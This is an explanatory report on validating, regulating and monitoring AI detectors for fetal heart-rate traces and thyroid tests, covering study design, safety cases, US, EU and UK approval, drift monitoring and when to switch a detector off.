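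The study used 800 half-hour traces from five American hospitals. The program labelled all of them, and ten experienced labour nurses labelled 80 each. Nine other nurses, who held an extra certificate in fetal monitoring, then judged the labels in panels of three. Each panel saw the program's and the nurse's labels side by side, without knowing which was which, and agreed on whether to accept one, both or neither. For each feature, the program passed if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference in acceptance rates was below 15 percentage points.

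| Feature | Nurses' labels accepted | Program's labels accepted | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.3% | 65.9% | 3.4 (−1.5 to 8.3) |
| Variability | 91.4% | 93.1% | −1.8 (−4.1 to 0.6) |
| Accelerations | 92.9% | 89.9% | 3.0 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Decelerations | 80.6% | 73.5% | 7.1 (3.7 to 10.6) |
| Type of deceleration | 74.0% | 64.9% | 9.1 (5.4 to 12.9) |
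| Contraction frequency | 43.0% | 34.8% | 8.3 (3.6 to 12.9) |
| Contraction duration | 44.0% | 21.9% | 22.1 (17.4 to 26.9) |

The program passed on every feature except contraction duration. Pardasani and colleagues then repeated that comparison, allowing differences of up to 20 seconds. The gap shrank to 13.8 points, but the upper end of the interval was 17.6, so the program would still have failed. The full paper corrects an earlier conference summary, in *Oral Concurrent Session 5* (2026), which called the results comparable "for all endpoints" although it included the 22.1-point gap.

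The program could pass on a feature and still be worse than the nurses. For four of the six features it passed on, the whole confidence interval is above zero, so the program was measurably worse. The 15-point margin came from an earlier study of how accurately programs find the baseline, and it is hard to justify for decelerations, which matter more in an emergency. The published rates imply that 152 of 784 traces contained decelerations. The nurses missed them in 14 traces and the program in 39. Pardasani and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may be too wide and that the program was less sensitive to decelerations.

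Five of the six researchers are GE HealthCare employees, and the sixth works for a consultancy that the company supported for the study. The data aren't public, for legal and commercial reasons. Hiding the source of each label protected the panel's decisions from favouritism, but not the choice of margin or the decision to reanalyse the one feature that failed.

Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the program protects babies, because the comparison didn't use any baby's condition at birth. The nurses, the panel and the program all applied the same definitions to the same traces. Pardasani, Vitullo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Development of a novel artificial intelligence algorithm for interpreting fetal heart rate* that the program had also learned from traces labelled by clinicians. If the experts overlook a sign of oxygen shortage, a program that copies them will overlook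 it too. The majority verdict in the study by Hruban and colleagues missed most babies with a low pH. *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* quotes a description of such programs as adding a "second evaluator with similar instructions". A second evaluator could still make records more consistent, which is a reasonable but much smaller claim.

### Subgroups, poor signals and unfamiliar cases

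A program can work well on average but badly for some groups of patients. Park and colleagues calculated separate AUROCs for premature and full-term babies, emergency and planned deliveries, and single and multiple pregnancies. At the three outside hospitals, these ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. But two groups with the same AUROC can have very different miss rates once the hospital sets a threshold, so developers should also report misses and false alarms for each group. For thyroid tests, the groups should include pregnant women and patients whose results come from different assays.

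Subgroups are often too small to test separately. The GE HealthCare study included only six underweight women, and one of its hospitals supplied just 16 traces. Pardasani and colleagues accept that such groups are too small. The 3/*n* rule applies to each group on its own, so showing a miss rate below 1% in twins would take 300 affected twins.

Many studies also leave out the traces that are hardest to read. Pardasani and colleagues excluded 285 of 2,924 records because they had less than 30 minutes of heart rate data. Park and colleagues excluded data with gaps of more than a minute. The DeepCTG study kept nearly all its cases by drawing straight lines across gaps of up to ten minutes, which could hide a long deceleration.

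A fairer test keeps every patient and reports errors separately for good and poor signals. If the program can't score an affected baby and doesn't warn staff, that should count as a miss. Suppose a test includes 300 affected babies, and the program detects all 290 that it can score but skips the other ten without warning staff. Its miss rate is 3.3%, though excluding those ten would give a rate of zero.

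Developers can also damage good traces on purpose, for example by deleting stretches or inserting the mother's pulse, and measure how much the score changes. They should include inputs that the program ought to reject, such as a TSH result in the wrong units. These tests cover only the failures that somebody has thought of. In October 2026, Latest Health News reported in *Radiofrequency (RF) Safety Considerations* that the UK medicines and devices regulator had identified three risks in wireless CTG systems: signal crossover, erroneous traces and dropouts. A test on archived traces from wired monitors would not have revealed these risks.

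### Silent running

During silent running, the program scores live patients but nobody treating them sees the result. Researchers can find out whether data arrive on time, how many flags a night shift would face and how often the program gives no score. If staff could see a correct flag, they might intervene and prevent the harm, which would make the flag look like a false alarm. Hiding the flags avoids this, although staff may still act on the trace itself. Researchers need to decide beforehand what they will do if the program gives an extreme score while staff seem unconcerned.

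Fit4Labour, an Oxford program, combines the CTG with the mother's medical history to estimate how well a baby will cope with labour. The Health Research Authority's *Fit4Labour app* page describes a plan, approved in 2022, to run it in real time on 100 women. At a 0.7% rate of poor outcomes, there is about an even chance that 100 labours would include none (0.993¹⁰⁰ = 0.495). A test of that size can check the reports and the connection to the monitors, but it can't measure the miss rate.

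Silent running should be easier for thyroid tests, because a laboratory can measure TSH in blood it already has. To test a program that predicts thyroid disease from routine results, the laboratory could measure TSH in every patient, including those the program didn't flag. If 8% of patients have thyroid disease, 3,750 patients would include about 300 cases.

No prospective test of a thyroid disease detector seems to have been published. *Development and preliminary validation of a machine learning system for thyroid dysfunction* reports AUROCs of 0.94 for an overactive thyroid and 0.91 for an underactive one, but the study was retrospective, using records from four Japanese hospitals. Gao and colleagues tested their system on live thyroid specimens, but it was designed to decide which results the laboratory could release, not to detect disease. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad found that prospective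 tests were less common than retrospective ones across clinical chemistry.

### Clinicians and software together

A program's accuracy matters less if staff ignore its correct flags or follow its wrong ones. Researchers can safely study how clinicians respond to the flags by having them read old traces with and without the program's help.

*Randomised study of human machine collaboration for cardiotocography interpretation during labour* (Ben M'Barek, Ben M'Barek and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepCTG with 211 midwives and doctors from 23 countries. Each participant could judge up to 100 traces, half of them from babies with a pH below 7.15. For a random two-thirds of the traces, participants saw the program's risk estimate and the features behind it.

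| | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 54.0% | 61.4% |
| Sensitivity | 49.3% | 61.7% |
| Specificity | 58.7% | 61.2% |

The program helped both junior and senior staff and made their answers more consistent. But their predictions only improved from almost guessing to slightly better than guessing. A clinician's prediction of acidaemia raised the odds of it by a factor of about 1.2 without the program (0.493 / 0.413) and 1.6 with it (0.617 / 0.388).

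The program alone was right more than 70% of the time, and even clinicians who saw its answers would have done better by copying them. Clinicians disagreed with the program on about 41% of traces when they couldn't see its answer and 32% when they could. (The paper gives these two figures the other way round, but only this order fits the overall disagreement rate of 34.6%.)

Conditions on a ward would be different. The participants saw the last 45 minutes before birth and the baby's birth weight, which staff can't know during labour. After each case they learned whether they had been right. The researchers left out caesareans. The traces came from CTU-UHB, which was also used in training and evaluating DeepCTG. A program with four features can't memorise many traces, but new ones would have been a better test. Two of the researchers hold shares in Genos Care, a company whose staff helped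 develop the program.

Usability is separate from accuracy. In *Multicenter Usability Evaluation and Co-Development of a Digital Decision-Support Tool*, Tome, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had 25 midwives and doctors at three English hospitals try Fit4Labour on invented cases. At the two hospitals that tested the final version, it averaged 86 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where a score above 80 counts as excellent. Staff still wanted proper training and worried about unreliable Wi-Fi and missing risk factors.

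In an analysis of more than 147,000 past births, Fit4Labour identified only about one in three of the babies who later showed severe signs of oxygen shortage or died. It used just the first 20 minutes of the trace, so even this detection rate could be valuable if staff acted in time. But a midwife who finds the program easy to use might trust a low score too much. Tome and colleagues plan a regulated clinical evaluation that will measure how quickly staff call for help.

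During supervised use with real patients, the hospital should keep its normal monitoring and have an experienced person review the program's advice. Researchers can then record which flags staff followed, which they rejected and why. They can't tell from these records alone whether a baby was healthy because staff acted on a flag or had never been in danger.

### Randomised trials since 2017

A randomised trial can test whether a detector helps by comparing similar groups of women. The INFANT trial found no benefit. *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* describes three trials, including INFANT, of programs that mostly imitated how people read a trace using guidelines. These trials don't show whether a program trained on babies' outcomes would help.

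*Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* gives a more favourable account of SisPorto, a Portuguese program. It cites an observational study in which encephalopathy and caesareans became less common at one hospital over 14 years. Training, staffing and treatment can also change over 14 years, so the software may not have caused the improvement. The review states that no large randomised trial has tested SisPorto, but Mendis and colleagues cite one that found no significant reduction in metabolic acidosis.

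Two newer trials don't appear to have reported results. TrialX's *Obstetric Risk Assessment & Cesarean-delivery in Labor Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence* page describes a trial, still recruiting at one hospital, that compares care with and without staff seeing a dashboard of risk estimates for women having their first baby. *FRI a Method of Reading Cardiotocography (CTG) in Labor* (2024) is the registration of a trial for women whose traces already worry staff. Half will have their traces assessed with the Fetal Reserve Index, an algorithm, and the rest will receive usual care.

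A trial at one hospital is unlikely to settle whether software prevents serious harm. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of poor outcomes without and with the program. If the program halved a rate of 0.7%, a trial would need about 13,400 women in total. If it cut the rate by a quarter, the trial would need about 62,000. Encephalopathy that needed cooling affected only 39 babies in INFANT, and detecting a halving of that rate would take about 112,000 women.

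A thyroid detector may not need a trial of its own. Doctors already know that prompt treatment protects newborns with congenital hypothyroidism, so a detector that finds more of these newborns, with an acceptable number of recalls, will almost certainly help. Finding more cases of mild subclinical hypothyroidism in older adults probably wouldn't help, since the TRUST trial found that treatment didn't improve their symptoms.

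### Reporting standards

Researchers have agreed on checklists for reporting most of these stages. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers prediction models, STARD-AI (2025) covers diagnostic accuracy, DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early use with real patients, and CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials.

| Standard | What researchers must report |
|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Sources of data, reasons for the sample size, handling of missing values, calibration as well as ranking, any differences between groups of patients |
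| STARD-AI | How they chose patients and divided the data, the reference standard, the threshold and whether they set it beforehand, counts of correct, wrong and unusable results |
| DECIDE-AI | Who used the program and with what training, how often they followed its advice, errors and harms, changes to the program during the study |
| CONSORT-AI | The program's version, handling of poor or missing inputs, how its output affected decisions, an analysis of its errors |

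These details would clear up several questions about the studies above. For example, a full account of how Miyata and colleagues divided their training data might explain why the AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.52. But the checklists don't set a minimum number of patients or a maximum miss rate, so researchers could report every item and still have tested their program on only 31 affected babies.

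## Safety cases, regulation and monitoring in use

Researchers who follow a reporting checklist describe how a program performed in one study, but a hospital has to decide whether the program will be safe with its own staff, patients and equipment. It can set out its reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

An inspector should be able to trace any claim in the safety case to its evidence. If a manufacturer claims that its detector flags 80% of babies with acidaemia, the file should show how many affected babies the test included, which pH counted as abnormal, which software version and threshold the testers used, and how many babies they left out. The hospital should also keep a list of known hazards, a log of incidents and a record of every change to the software.

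### The English clinical safety standards

In England, DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use it. The current versions are 4.2 and 3.2 respectively, both from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0160 did not cover medical devices until 2018, as NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) explains.

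DCB0129 requires a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, which a clinical safety officer reviews. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* contrasts DCB0129 with ISO 14971, the international standard on medical device risk, which also covers risks to users and the environment. The manufacturer of a CTG detector would normally follow both standards.

By law, NHS bodies need only "have regard to" the current version of DCB0160, although the NHS comparison describes it as mandatory. They have to take it into account but could depart from it for a good reason. Parliament has since strengthened the duty in the underlying law to "must comply" and extended it to IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future versions to use these powers.

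A consultation on revising both standards closed in September 2026. In 11 focus groups the year before, participants said the standards lacked rules for AI and needed stronger requirements for monitoring after installation. A hospital that meets both standards therefore still needs another method for assuring the safety of the part of a detector that learns from data.

### Applying AMLAS to an anomaly detector

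*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a six-stage method for building a safety case for machine learning. The stages cover the program's role in the wider system, safety requirements, data, training, testing and installation. At each stage, the developers write down their evidence and the argument it supports.

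Developers of a CTG detector start with a requirement for the whole ward, such as "an experienced clinician reviews a dangerous trace in time". They then turn this into a measurable requirement for the program, such as a maximum miss rate at a stated false-alarm rate. They also need a robustness requirement, such as keeping the miss rate below a limit when a fifth of the signal is missing. A high AUROC doesn't show that the detector meets either requirement, because it isn't tied to a threshold.

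AMLAS is mainly meant for programs that learn from labelled examples, so it needs some adjustment for anomaly detectors. Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers often leave their requirements implicit in the training data, which works badly for rare events. The problem is extreme for a detector trained only on healthy cases, because its training data contain no examples of the danger.

A one-class detector also needs different training data, with enough of every kind of healthy case, such as sleeping fetuses or older adults, and as few undetected ill cases as possible. Hawkins and colleagues cite DeepMind's model for predicting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. A thyroid detector with the same imbalance would be trained on little data from women, who make up most thyroid patients.

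The method takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a car's automatic emergency braking system for avoiding pedestrians, and describes a process that produces 34 pieces of evidence. A hospital can't create most of these itself, so it should ask the manufacturer for them before buying.

### A safety case for a CTG detector

The intended use could read as follows. The detector analyses CTGs recorded during labour from women at least 37 weeks pregnant with one baby, and flags unusual traces for an experienced midwife or obstetrician to review. Staff still read every trace themselves, and the detector never recommends a caesarean.

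The top claim is that adding the detector on this ward doesn't increase the risk of serious harm to mothers or babies compared with normal monitoring. The claim is deliberately modest because no large trial has shown that CTG software prevents harm. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparison with an existing system as one way to decide how much risk is acceptable.

| Hazard | Likely causes | Controls | Evidence |
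|---|---|---|---|
| No flag for a baby in danger | Unfamiliar pattern, or the mother's pulse on the trace | Staff keep reading traces; separate check of the mother's pulse | Miss rate in unseen births, with its upper confidence limit |
| False reassurance from a poor signal | Loose sensor, long gaps | "No score" message and a bedside check | Tests on deliberately damaged traces |
| Old score stays on the screen | Software crash, lost connection | Time of last score; independent alarm if updates stop | Tests in which engineers disconnect the system |
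| Nobody answers a flag | Busy shift, unclear responsibility | Named responder and automatic escalation | Drills by day and night; response times |
| Unnecessary caesarean | Staff treat a flag as a diagnosis | Obstetrician assesses the whole situation first | Caesarean rates and reviews during supervised use |

A rough calculation shows why staff have to keep reading the traces. The neural network that Mendis and colleagues tested found 45% of babies with a low pH at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Suppose it can score 95% of such traces on a ward and staff answer 90% of its flags in time. The share of these babies who get a timely review because of the program is then

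0.45 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.38

The other 62% depend on staff noticing the problem themselves. If the hospital checked traces less often because of the program, the top claim would no longer hold.

### A safety case for a thyroid detector

This detector would work in a laboratory that tests adults who aren't pregnant. It compares TSH with free T4, if available, and with the patient's earlier results. It adds a "possible hypothyroidism" comment to some reports and holds inconsistent results for staff to check.

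The top claim is that patients face no greater risk from missed disease, wrong results or unnecessary treatment than under the laboratory's existing rules.

| Hazard | Likely causes | Controls | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pituitary disease | Only a TSH result is available | Note on the report; both tests whenever a doctor suspects it | Free T4 in a sample of patients with normal TSH |
| Wrong result reaches the doctor | Interfering antibodies, biotin, swapped sample | Second assay; question about supplements | Tests on samples with known faults |
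| Unnecessary levothyroxine | Doctor treats after a single flag | Comment advising a repeat test | Share of flagged patients retested before treatment |
| Late result | Too many held results for the staff | Time limit for each held result | Release times in the busiest weeks |
| Patient never has the repeat test | Lost message, missed appointment | List of overdue patients | Share retested within three months |

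The controls for pituitary disease are weak because the laboratory often does not measure free T4 and a sample of a few hundred patients will probably include no new cases. Measuring free T4 in everybody would cost more and cause more false alarms. If the laboratory decides against it, the safety case should describe the remaining risk and name the person who accepted it.

### Poor signals, failed software and unanswered flags

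When a CTG is too poor to score, the screen should display "no score" and the reason, never the colour for a normal trace. The midwife can then move the sensor, check the mother's pulse or listen with a handheld device. A ward might set a limit of 15 minutes without a score, after which a senior midwife comes to the bedside. This limit can't replace the midwife's judgment, since a dangerous fall in the baby's heart rate can develop much faster.

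A program that freezes is more dangerous than one that visibly stops, because staff may trust a reassuring score that is half an hour old. A separate program should therefore sound an alarm if no new score arrives on schedule. The CTG machine must keep recording if the detector crashes. In the laboratory, a crash should send all results back to the old rules or to manual review, and never cause them to be released automatically.

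Every flag also needs a person responsible for answering it and a time limit. To meet NICE's three-minute limit for calling an obstetrician about a low heart rate, a hospital might send an unanswered flag to the midwife in charge after one minute and to the obstetrician after two. A ten-minute limit may be acceptable for a trace that is slowly getting worse. These times are examples, and each hospital should test its own in drills, including at night.

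A flagged thyroid result can go unaddressed for months without anyone noticing. Each month, the laboratory could list patients with a TSH above 10 mIU/L and no second test within three months, then contact their doctors.

### Approval in the United States

US regulation depends mostly on what the manufacturer intends the software to do. The law exempts decision-support software from device rules if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or monitor. It must work with medical information about the patient or with other medical knowledge. It must support a health professional's decision, and the professional must be able to check the basis of its advice so that they need not rely mainly on the program.

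A CTG detector is a medical device because it analyses a signal and so fails the first condition for exemption. A thyroid program that applies a published formula to reported results and shows the calculation might be exempt. An isolation forest is unlikely to qualify, since a doctor can't easily check why a hundred random trees gave a patient a high score.

Fetal monitoring systems and TSH tests are both in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Manufacturers usually get clearance for such a device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That doesn't normally require a trial showing better patient outcomes, so a hospital should check exactly what the clearance covers.

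Manufacturers can also get some later changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report that the FDA, in its guidance, asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will make and test them, and assess their effects. For example, a plan might allow yearly retraining of a CTG detector if its miss rate doesn't rise on a fixed set of test births and its false-alarm rate rises by no more than one percentage point. Using the detector for premature babies would be a new purpose and would need its own review.

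The plan should also require some new test births each year. Otherwise the manufacturer may gradually select versions that suit the old ones.

### Approval in the European Union

The two detectors would fall under different EU regulations. A CTG detector comes under the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), probably in class IIb or III, the two highest, depending on the decisions it is meant to support. A program that works only on blood results comes under the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR). A program for adult thyroid tests would usually be in class B, the second lowest of four. One for newborn screening for congenital hypothyroidism would be in class C because a missed case can lead to severe disability. All these classes require an assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body.

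The AI Act adds further requirements for high-risk systems, including data quality, record keeping and human oversight. AI in a medical device is high-risk if a notified body must assess the device, so both detectors would normally count. After the postponement in July 2026, these requirements apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028.

Manufacturers will still have to satisfy both sets of rules. Morgan Lewis expects the EU to build AI requirements into device law or its guidance as part of wider reforms (*Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments*, 2026), so the details may change before 2028. During the delay, the MDR and IVDR still require manufacturers to show that their devices are safe and perform as claimed.

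### Approval in the United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under 2002 regulations based on older EU directives, and it also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark. According to IMDRF (2026), an international forum of device regulators, the law in force in March 2026 would end this acceptance in June 2028 or June 2030, depending on which EU law a device met.

In October 2026 the UK government decided to accept CE marks on medical devices indefinitely. The decision effectively shelves a plan to require separate British approval by 2030, according to *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition* (Law, 2026). *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the decision covers devices that meet current EU regulations but still needs legislation.

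Separate draft regulations would match British device classes more closely to risk, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026). They would also create a route for relying on approvals from trusted foreign regulators. In *UK medical devices reform*, Summerfield, Ramsay and colleagues expect the government to adopt the regulations in December 2026, with the first provisions in force in June 2027 and the foreign-approval route in mid-2028. Medilink South West, a trade body, advises manufacturers in *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026* to check whether their software processes could support predetermined change control plans.

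The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also set up a commission on AI, which reported in September 2026. It recommended staged authorisation, in which a new program starts under close supervision, as well as continuous monitoring, a public way to look up incidents and stronger enforcement powers (*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The government accepted all 44 recommendations (Robinson, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, 2026), but they aren't yet legal requirements. The MHRA is testing the approach in its AI Airlock, a supervised trial scheme for AI devices (*UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026*, 2026).

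Staged authorisation would suit a thyroid detector better than a CTG detector. A laboratory can follow up thousands of blood results in a few weeks. At the rate in the INFANT trial, a maternity unit with 5,000 births a year would see about 35 poor outcomes in a year of supervised use. A year would be long enough to reveal a confusing screen or more flags than staff can handle, but not a rare type of missed case.

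### A monitoring plan

An approved detector can get worse without any change to its code because of drift, a change in patients, equipment or practice that alters its error rates. For example, a maternity unit may buy new sensors or use more oxytocin. Guidelines also change. When NICE classified all late decelerations as red in November 2025, traces that experts had labelled under the old rules became a slightly outdated guide to what staff should act on.

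| What to measure | CTG detector | Thyroid detector |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Monthly, by type of sensor | Daily, with high and low TSH counted separately |
| PPV | Expert review of a random sample of flags, plus the baby's condition | Repeat test or second assay |
| Misses | Review of every poor outcome, flagged or not | Extra tests on a random sample of unflagged patients |
| Response time | From flag to bedside review | From flag to repeat test |
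| Patient groups | Ethnicity, induced labour, obesity | Age, sex, levothyroxine use |

The flag rate is the easiest measure to monitor because it doesn't require a confirmed diagnosis. If a CTG detector normally flags 10% of labours and the unit monitors 400 a month, it should raise about 40 flags. Chance alone would rarely take the number below 22 or above 58 (three standard deviations either way), so a month with 65 flags needs an explanation. An unchanged flag rate is weaker evidence that performance is unchanged, because more false alarms can hide a drop in correct flags.

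Reviewers need a random sample of flags to measure PPV, because choosing only the most alarming ones will make it look too high. For CTGs, they should record separately whether the trace was abnormal and whether the baby was ill. The PPV of red alerts in the INFANT trial was very different depending on which of the two was used.

Misses are harder to find because nobody routinely reviews unflagged cases. Suppose a thyroid detector flags 500 of 10,000 patients, and 200 of them prove to have the condition. The laboratory then runs extra tests on 500 of the 9,500 unflagged patients and finds one more case. Scaling up to all 9,500 gives about 19 misses and a sensitivity of 200 / 219, or 91%. But the estimate of misses rests on a single case, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 65% to nearly 100%. The laboratory would have to pool many such samples before it could trust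 the figure.

Random sampling would work even less well for CTGs, where perhaps one unflagged labour in 1,000 ends badly. It is better to start from the babies who did badly and check whether the detector flagged them. Suppose the safety case claims a sensitivity of 80%. A hospital with 35 affected babies a year should then expect seven misses. It would see 13 or more by chance only 1.4% of the time, so 13 would be a sensible trigger for an investigation. But if sensitivity had fallen to 60%, the hospital would still have about a 30% chance of seeing fewer than 13 misses that year. Hospitals that use the same detector therefore need to pool their results, especially to compare patient groups.

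Monitoring data can also bias the next version of a program. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a system whose output influenced the staff who labelled new cases. Those labels then became part of the retraining data and affected how well the updated version seemed to perform. A hospital can reduce this problem by having some cases labelled by people who haven't seen the program's output.

All this takes staff time. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said that the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

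### A new TSH assay that reads 10% higher

Suppose a laboratory buys a new TSH assay that reads 10% higher than the old one for every patient. The patients' health hasn't changed, and the detector still flags any TSH outside 0.38 to 4.34 mIU/L, the reference interval in Gao and colleagues' study.

If the logarithms of healthy people's results follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is (ln 4.34 − ln 0.38) / 3.92, or 0.62. The new assay adds ln 1.1, or 0.095, to every logarithm, which is 0.15 standard deviations. The upper limit was 1.96 standard deviations above the average and is now 1.81 above it, so the share of healthy people who exceed it rises from 2.5% to 3.5%. The lower limit is now further from the average, so the share below it falls from 2.5% to 1.7%.

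| In 10,000 healthy people | Old assay | New assay | Results needed to notice the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags for high TSH | 250 | 354 | 2,000 |
| Flags for low TSH | 250 | 173 | 3,700 |
| All flags | 500 | 527 | 59,000 |
| Typical TSH (geometric mean, mIU/L) | 1.28 | 1.41 | 380 |

(The last column is the number of results at which the change equals three standard errors. An alarm set at that level would then have about an even chance of going off.)

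High flags rise by 42%, and every extra one is a false alarm, but total flags rise by only 5% because low flags fall. A laboratory that tracked only the total could take months to notice the change, but it could notice within a day by tracking average TSH if it handled about 800 specimens a day, as in Gao and colleagues' study.

Lorde and colleagues describe monitoring the average of patient results as a supplement to ordinary quality control, in which staff test a sample of known concentration at set times and may not detect a fault until hours later. Patient averages can trigger false alarms because the mix of patients changes during the day and week. For example, a morning thyroid clinic could raise the average TSH without any fault in the assay.

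Other common checks would miss the shift. Lorde and colleagues cite one limit for acceptable bias, a quarter of the combined variation within and between people. For TSH that is about 16% (a quarter of 62%), so a 10% shift would pass. AUROC wouldn't change if the detector ranked patients by TSH alone, because the shift would leave their order the same. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad recommend testing a program with realistic errors of this kind before it goes into use.

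If the new assay reads 10% higher throughout the range, multiplying both limits by 1.1 gives 0.42 and 4.77 and flags the same people as before. Real differences are seldom that constant, so the laboratory should first run both assays on the same samples. It also has to correct comparisons with earlier results. Gao and colleagues' system holds a TSH result that has risen by more than 62%, but if the earlier result came from the old assay, a true rise of about 47% would be enough (1.47 × 1.1 ≈ 1.62).

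A shift in the other direction could do more harm in newborn screening. With a cut-off of 8 mIU/L, the programme in Minas Gerais would have flagged 86 of 109 affected babies at the first test. If its assay had read 10% lower, the cut-off would have been equivalent to 8.9 mIU/L on the old scale, and the programme would have flagged only about 78. The only visible sign of the eight additional missed cases would have been a drop in recalls, which would have looked like an improvement.

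### Changing the threshold and switching the detector off

Any senior clinician on duty should be able to switch off a CTG detector, but nobody should be able to change its threshold during a shift. Switching it off returns the ward to normal monitoring, whose risks staff already know. Raising the threshold on a busy night would reduce alerts, but the detector would miss more abnormal traces and nobody would know how many more.

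Threshold changes should go through a small group that includes an obstetrician, a midwife and the clinical safety officer, or the equivalent laboratory staff for a thyroid detector. The group should first apply the new threshold to recent local cases and count the extra misses and false alarms. It should then update the safety case, tell the staff and record the date, so that nobody later mistakes the effect of the change for drift. The new threshold also has to stay within the range the manufacturer has validated, because outside that range the hospital may become legally responsible for a modified device.

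Some faults justify switching the detector off at once, such as attaching a score to the wrong patient, showing a normal score when there is no signal, or failing to deliver flags. Others, such as an unexplained jump in the flag rate or a year with 13 misses, allow time to investigate first. The hospital should agree on these rules before installation, because withdrawing the detector is harder once the hospital has paid for it and reorganised a ward around it. Staff also need regular practice without the detector so that switching it off does not become a hazard.

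NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* advises reporting a serious fault to the manufacturer, the organisation that commissions the service and the national incident system. The hospital also has to find out when the fault began and which patients it affected. A laboratory can rerun the corrected program on its stored results and call back anyone whose flag changes. A maternity unit can review the traces and tell the families what went wrong, but most of the babies will already have been born.
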